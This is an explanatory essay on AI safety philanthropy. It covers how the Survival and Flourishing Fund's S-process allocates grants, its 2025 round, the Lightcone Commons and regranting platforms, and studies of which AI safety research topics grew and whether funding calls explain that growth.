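Suppose a donor has $200,000 and splits it equally between two recommenders, Ruth and Omar. A theory group, a testing laboratory and a policy institute have applied.

| Applicant | Ruth's first dollar (*a*) | Omar's first dollar (*a*) | Further money is worth nothing after (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Testing laboratory | 6 | 6 | $360,000 |
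| Policy institute | 0 | 10 | $200,000 |

Ruth's money goes to the theory group until the group has $80,000. Another dollar there is then worth 10 × (1 − 80 ÷ 200) = 6 to her, the same as the first dollar to the laboratory. Omar's money goes to the policy institute until it reaches the same point. Each of them has $20,000 left. The software gives $8,000 of it to their favourite and $12,000 to the laboratory, so that the next dollar is worth the same to them in either place.

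A funder who averaged the two recommenders' numbers would start the laboratory at 6 and the others at 5. The laboratory would receive the first $60,000 alone, and the three would then share the rest.

| Applicant | S-process | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | $88,000 | $40,000 |
| Testing laboratory | $24,000 | $120,000 |
| Policy institute | $88,000 | $40,000 |

Averaging is the better method if the donor thinks both recommenders are equally likely to be right and trusts their numbers, because it puts each dollar where its expected value is highest. But it rewards exaggeration. If Omar doubled all his numbers, averaging would give the policy institute $80,000 and the theory group nothing. The S-process would give the same grants as before, because it uses only the order in which each recommender would spend the money.

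The split also depends on how much the donor trusts Ruth and Omar. If he values the first dollar Ruth directs at 9 and the first dollar Omar directs at 6, and each value falls by 1 for every $40,000 that person directs, Ruth directs $160,000 and Omar $40,000. The theory group then gets $100,000, the laboratory $60,000 and the policy institute $40,000.

The S-process has its own weaknesses. If Ruth expects Omar to support the laboratory, she can pretend to have no interest in it. All her money then goes to the theory group, which ends up with $100,000, and Omar pays the laboratory's whole grant, now $15,000. Applicants can also gain by claiming that they could use more money. If the theory group persuades Ruth that its limit is $400,000 rather than $200,000, its grant rises from $88,000 to $100,000, though its work is no better. For this reason, the 2021 recommender advised applicants to ask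 for a lot.

### What the fund supported in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33m in recommendations from twelve recommenders, well above the planned $10–20m. Almost all of it was general support for organisations rather than funding for a described project. Besides a Main Track, the fund ran a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track, each with its own three recommenders. It created these two tracks because political movements tend to claim one value or the other, which makes both hard to represent by consensus.

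The recommenders had very unequal influence. Those on the Freedom Track directed $13.99m, compared with a planned $2–4m, while those on the Fairness Track directed only $1.8m. Tallinn may have trusted the Freedom Track recommenders more, or the Fairness Track recommenders may have found fewer applicants worth supporting.

The fund also added a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated judge that averages everyone's curves. It directed $3.58m, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR AI, a safety research non-profit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received almost all of its $1.6m through the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated judge, though by then the institute may already have had enough money from its supporters. At least two recommenders publicly disowned the grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which still received $667,000.

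By one outside count, about $29m of the total, or 86%, went to organisations working on AI, and most of the rest went to biosecurity. Earlier rounds spent more on other dangers, such as nuclear war. The AI grants supported forecasting, journalism, policy campaigns, help for whistleblowers and the mathematical theory of idealised agents. Eight organisations received about a third of the money. One of them, Lightcone Infrastructure, had helped build the software.

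The S-process can support an unusual idea only if at least one recommender likes it. One recommender in the 2021 round reported that most of its $9.6m went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund had no formal link to the movement, and that the other recommenders mostly reasoned in the movement's terms. The recommenders also struggled to find enough good applicants. Any one of them, given the whole budget, would have returned a large part of it, and the round spent nearly all of it only by combining their lists. The method therefore widened the choice, but only within the recommenders' range of opinion.

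For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with specialist recommenders for each, to diversify what it supports. It also tries to make its grantees less dependent on Tallinn by pledging to match outside donations. These pledges made up about $9.7m of its 2025 recommendations. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, has to raise about $2.8m elsewhere to collect its full $696,000. Matching brings in less new money than it appears to if the other donors would have given anyway.

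### Lightcone Commons and regrantors

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, opened the method to more donors in the summer of 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform where funders can rank projects themselves or follow evaluators, who receive 2% of the money they direct. Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. If two funders with equal budgets would give up to $100,000 and $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. Nobody can veto another funder's grant.

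Other participants can see evaluators' rankings by default, which may discourage the kind of pretence Ruth could use. The platform dropped the requirement for a speculation grant and the special treatment of matching pledges. It has since made the funding decisions for its first round, and Habryka plans a round every three months.

Lightcone Commons brings in more sources of money than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about three-fifths of the sums Habryka listed for the first round. Two of the evaluators he named, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, were also recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, and Habryka is an evaluator himself. Other funders can bring their own evaluators, which is probably the platform's best chance of widening the range of opinion.

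A simpler way to add judges is regranting, in which a funder gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the grants. Manifund, a platform founded in 2023, publishes its regrantors' decisions and can pay within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators do similar work. They gave the Secure AI Project $520,000, and it kept the full amount although recommenders later thought it should have $383,000. Regranting could also ease Coefficient Giving's staff shortage. The commenter who criticised Coefficient Giving's blind spots had sent it about ten names, and reported that many of these people would not leave research but would be interested in a regranting budget.

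Lightcone Commons lets regrantors recover their money. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round supports it, the $10,000 goes back into the regrantor's budget. This lets a small budget support many projects in turn, but it also gives regrantors a reason to back what the evaluators will like. Funders can partly refund grants that nearly qualified and enlarge the budgets of regrantors whose choices turn out well. A regrantor who supports a project that no evaluator wants will need a funder willing to top up the budget.

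## Which AI safety problems became central, and how much the calls explain

Grant records leave out the research that companies, universities and volunteers did without a grant. To find out which problems became central, several teams have counted papers, and their answers depend on which papers they include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss the simplest definition, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that people in the field often talk about AI safety in ways that conflict with this definition. For example, a study of racial bias in hiring software fits the definition, but most researchers who map the field would put it under AI ethics.

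### What the maps count

*Whose Safety?*, which Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro, is the most detailed map of the field. Silva used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. The model labelled 2,182 of them as AI safety, which Silva defined narrowly as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

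With a broader definition, the field is larger and grew more slowly. *Brainrot* (2026) includes subjects such as discrimination and hate speech, and counts more than 2,000 safety papers at leading conferences in 2025. That was about 12% of the total, up from about 9% in 2022. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted research on robustness and verification as safety. Silva found that only 27% of the papers they had called safety were in Silva's own safety class, and that most of the others were under reliability or general machine learning.

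Companies publish some of their research outside conferences. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024, and assigned each to a single subject. It could not count research that the companies kept private.

The table compares Silva's conference papers with the company papers. The two sets of categories match only roughly.

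| Subject | Conference papers, 2020–25 | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 19 (24%) |
| Attacks on models and robustness | 549 (25%) | 10 (13%) |
| Training and supervising models, including with human feedback | 511 (23%) | 31 (39%) |
| Evaluations and audits | 115 (5%) | 9 (11%) |
| Mathematical theory of agents | 37 (2%) | No matching category |
| Interaction among many AI systems | 19 (1%) | 0 |
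| Studies with human participants (a method used across subjects) | About 24 (1%) | Not counted |

The conference figures probably understate how common evaluations were, because Silva left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the special conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many new tests appear. The map could therefore miss much of the work funded through Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call, which accounted for most of the funder's technical grants in 2024.

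A subject's share can also fall while research on it grows. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, but the number of papers rose from 19 to about 417.

### Three explanations and their timing

Funding calls, company agendas and better models could each have produced this pattern. If calls were the main cause, the topics they named should have grown after the awards, and faster than similar topics that no funder named. If companies set the agenda, their papers should have come first, on problems whose solutions improved their products. If better models were the cause, many topics should have grown at about the same time, including some that AI safety funders had no reason to support.

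The timing of the growth in safety papers fits the arrival of chatbots best. In Silva's data, the largest proportional jump came between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a conference paper often appears a year or more after the research begins. Research on attacking and restricting models grew most, which also fits this explanation, because chatbots with millions of users gave researchers systems to attack.

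Topics with little connection to safety also grew. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that papers on training models to match people's preferences passed 200 a year by 2025, as did papers on reasoning and on handling long texts. AI safety calls are unlikely to explain the growth of research on long texts.

The calls were also small compared with the growth. Good Ventures names 24 recipients of grants from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. If each published four safety papers at these conferences in 2024 that they would not otherwise have written, which is probably generous, that would be 96 papers, about a sixth of the year's total. The calls could have had a larger effect, because this estimate leaves out students who stayed in the field and people who changed topic without a grant. Nobody has measured that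 effect.

### Learning from human feedback

Long before any AI safety call, researchers were studying how machines could learn what people want. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000 for working out a goal from observed behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 call paid for more work of this kind, including a project by Russell.

In a 2017 paper, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind trained systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. In 2018 researchers proposed ways to extend the idea to tasks that people cannot easily judge, and by 2022 companies were using it to train language models. Open Philanthropy's call for "techniques for enhancing human feedback" came out in October 2021, four years after the 2017 paper.

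Company agendas explain the focus on human feedback better than calls do. Delaney and colleagues looked at what companies gain from each kind of safety research in reputation, regulatory compliance and product usefulness. Human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to offend people and more likely to answer their questions well, so companies would have wanted it whether or not they worried about advanced AI. Almost two-fifths of the companies' safety papers were on human feedback.

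The 2021 call may have influenced which parts of the topic academics studied. Open Philanthropy asked specifically for methods of supervising systems whose work people cannot check, which companies have less immediate use for. But Silva counted only 113 papers on such supervision over six years, compared with 398 on alignment training in general, which was useful for products.

### Interpretability

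Interpretability also predates the calls, though much of the early work was called explainable AI. The Future of Life Institute funded some of it in 2015, and interpretability was already the largest subject in Silva's small 2020 sample. Open Philanthropy made it one of its four research directions in 2021. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published 19 papers on it between January 2022 and July 2024.

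Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI safety, tries to work out which parts of a network carry out which steps. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for it misguided. He attributes its popularity to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the grantmakers active in this area. Hendrycks's explanation combines company agendas and funding, and the dates can't separate their effects because the call and the companies' papers came within a few months of each other.

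Interpretability was also easy for language-processing researchers to take up. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can do useful work without the largest models and that the results suit academic journals and conferences. Transformer quotes two language-processing researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on why their colleagues moved into the subject: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

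The calls probably made more difference to interpretability than to human feedback, because companies gain less from interpretability and it suits small academic teams. But the size of the growth is uncertain. Silva counted any research that gives general insight into how models reason, even in toy models, so the total includes people who may have had no interest in AI safety.

Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. If academics keep publishing more papers on the subject while companies publish fewer, that would be evidence that funders and universities can sustain the topic without the companies.

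### Mathematical theory

The mathematical theory of idealised agents once made up much of the field, and the Future of Life Institute funded some of it in 2015 and 2018. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy considered such work only if applicants could show how it would help with deep learning.

In Silva's data, theory fell from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, even though the count went from about six papers to eight. Its share fell because the rest of the field grew, mostly through experiments on language models. Better models made those experiments easier, but they did not make it easier to prove results about idealised agents.

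Calls explain more about theory than about the central topics, because theorists had few other sources of money. Companies had little commercial reason to pay them. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on designing systems that are safe from the start, the category closest to this work. Open Philanthropy could therefore limit the growth of theory by leaving it out of its call, which fits Gläser's view that funders steer most effectively by declining to pay. But nobody knows how many theorists would have applied to a broader call in 2021. Many theorists also publish on forums that Silva did not cover.

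The size of this neglect also depends on the definition. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which used a broader sample, found that about 10% of papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing the algorithms. Much of that work came from control engineering and verification, whose researchers can apply to ordinary science funders.

### Research with human participants

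Few AI safety researchers study people directly. About 1% of the papers Silva classified as safety included studies with human participants, compared with 10.5% of the 4,226 classified as ethics. The definitions cause part of the gap, because Silva placed research on harm to people under ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found the same pattern in 3,555 papers. Safety papers almost never used methods that involve affected people in the research, but the study defined ethics as everything published at two ethics conferences.

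Safety researchers have long relied on people to judge what models produce, as in learning from human feedback, but there they study the model and not the raters. None of the four directions in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call was about how AI affects its users. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (Science, July 2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson objected that the field's technical agenda could not answer the critical questions. They argued for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Open Philanthropy's November 2023 call for research on the effects of language models left room for such work, but Open Philanthropy paid out little under it.

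In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked AI safety and ethics researchers why studies of people are rare in their fields. They surveyed 93 and interviewed 17. On average, respondents in every discipline valued human research more than they practised it. They rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8.

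One interviewee had planned a roughly $300,000 experiment on how people's brains respond when they work with AI, but the loss of a major grant ended the plan. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are two people's estimates, and the second probably leaves out salaries, but the gap is large enough to influence what a doctoral student chooses. Interviewees also described fraudulent survey respondents, delays for ethics approval and supervisors who opposed working with human subjects. One recalled a colleague midway through a large human study who wanted to go back to benchmarks, which take only a few months.

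AI safety funders could have paid for the experiment. The average project grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call would have covered half of it, and the average award from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call would have covered two such experiments. The funders' choice of topics therefore explains some of the neglect, but not all of it, because a computer scientist also needs the skills to run an experiment on people. Technical researchers in the survey reported more uncertainty about the methods than sociotechnical researchers did, and they collaborated less often across disciplines. Adding "human studies" to a call's list of topics would not have removed those obstacles unless the call also paid for a psychologist and an extra year.

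Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings together safety and ethics researchers, and the interviewees were volunteers. Both groups were probably more sympathetic to human research than the field as a whole.

Technical change is now making this research more common. Nobody could run a large experiment on emotional dependence on chatbots, or on the effects of their flattery, until millions of people talked to them. Researchers have published both kinds of experiment since 2025. The lack of capable chatbots does not explain the whole gap, because ethics researchers had already been studying people's experience of face recognition and automated decisions for years.

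### Did a closed community set the agenda?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, makes the broadest criticism. It describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and traces the group's ideas largely to effective altruism and worries about human extinction. According to the paper, online forums and careers advice bring people in, and forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prizes strengthen the group's beliefs. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence what others regard as the problem.

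The history of the calls supports parts of this account, since winners of one call helped to write the next and a few funders supply most of the philanthropic money. The account also fits Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83% of collaborations in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences stayed within one of the two fields. But ethics researchers kept to their own field almost as much as safety researchers did, so a small group of funders cannot be the only cause of the separation.

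Silva gives an example of a harm that such a boundary can hide. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, and the training that makes chatbots polite, worked badly for speakers of African American English. The harm came from safety measures, but the authors described it as an ethics problem. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

A 2025 review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggests that AI safety research covers a wide range of problems. They searched two databases for papers on AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They also followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers in total. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including the theory of uncontrollable superintelligence. They conclude that AI safety extends ordinary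 engineering safety and that most of it does not depend on a belief in existential risk.

This refutes the claim that only one community works on safe AI, but not the claim that one community controls the field's agenda and money. An engineer who makes an image classifier robust to blurred photographs may never have heard of Open Philanthropy. The review's search also ended in November 2023 and excluded forum posts and most preprints, where the community Ahmed describes does much of its writing. One of the 11 influential papers was the list of research priorities behind the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call, which is a sign of that call's reach.

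Silva's counts are harder to reconcile with the idea that a closed circle decided what everyone studied. This community worries most about AI systems that deceive their developers, escape control or help to make weapons, but 28 of the 2,182 papers were on deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. If the funders' concerns had determined what conferences published, there should have been many more. The community publishes much of its work on these subjects elsewhere, so its influence may be strong on forums and in non-profit laboratories but weak at the big conferences. Ahmed's account would then describe one part of the field well and the larger, academic part less well.

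Practical limits also explain why some of these subjects were slow to start. In 2015 no AI system could have carried out a plan to deceive its developers, so researchers studying deception had to use theory or toy examples. Deep learning made up only a small part of what the Future of Life Institute funded that year. Whatever funders preferred, researchers could not experiment on dangerous systems until companies built systems capable enough to test.

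### Cooperative AI as a test

Research on how AI systems interact with one another helps test these explanations because it gained a dedicated funder while companies showed little interest. The Cooperative AI Foundation began in 2021 to support work on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. If a funder alone can make a topic central, this one should have grown.

Safety research on many interacting systems was not new, and the Future of Life Institute had funded three projects on it in 2015. In Silva's map, it accounts for 19 of 2,182 papers over six years, a period that includes the foundation's first five years. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it up to July 2024, although DeepMind had published research on interacting systems in general. They expected progress to be slow without money from governments, philanthropists or universities, because companies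 had little to gain.

The foundation had not made the topic central at the main conferences by 2025. That is some evidence that one specialised funder cannot do alone what company interest and better models did for human feedback, but weaker evidence that the foundation had no effect. Silva gave each paper one main subject, so a study of two chatbots that learn to collude could have counted as red-teaming, and a paper on how game-playing programs learn to share resources could have counted as general machine learning. The sample also excluded papers at workshops and in economics journals.

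Silva also published no yearly figures for the subject, so the map doesn't show whether the 19 papers came before or after the foundation's first grants. A fair test would compare counts from both periods with those for a similar topic that has no funder of its own. The companies' incentives may change before anyone runs that test. A company whose shopping agent has to bargain with another company's sales agent has a commercial reason to study how the two agents interact. If the subject then grows, the foundation's grants will be only one of several possible causes.
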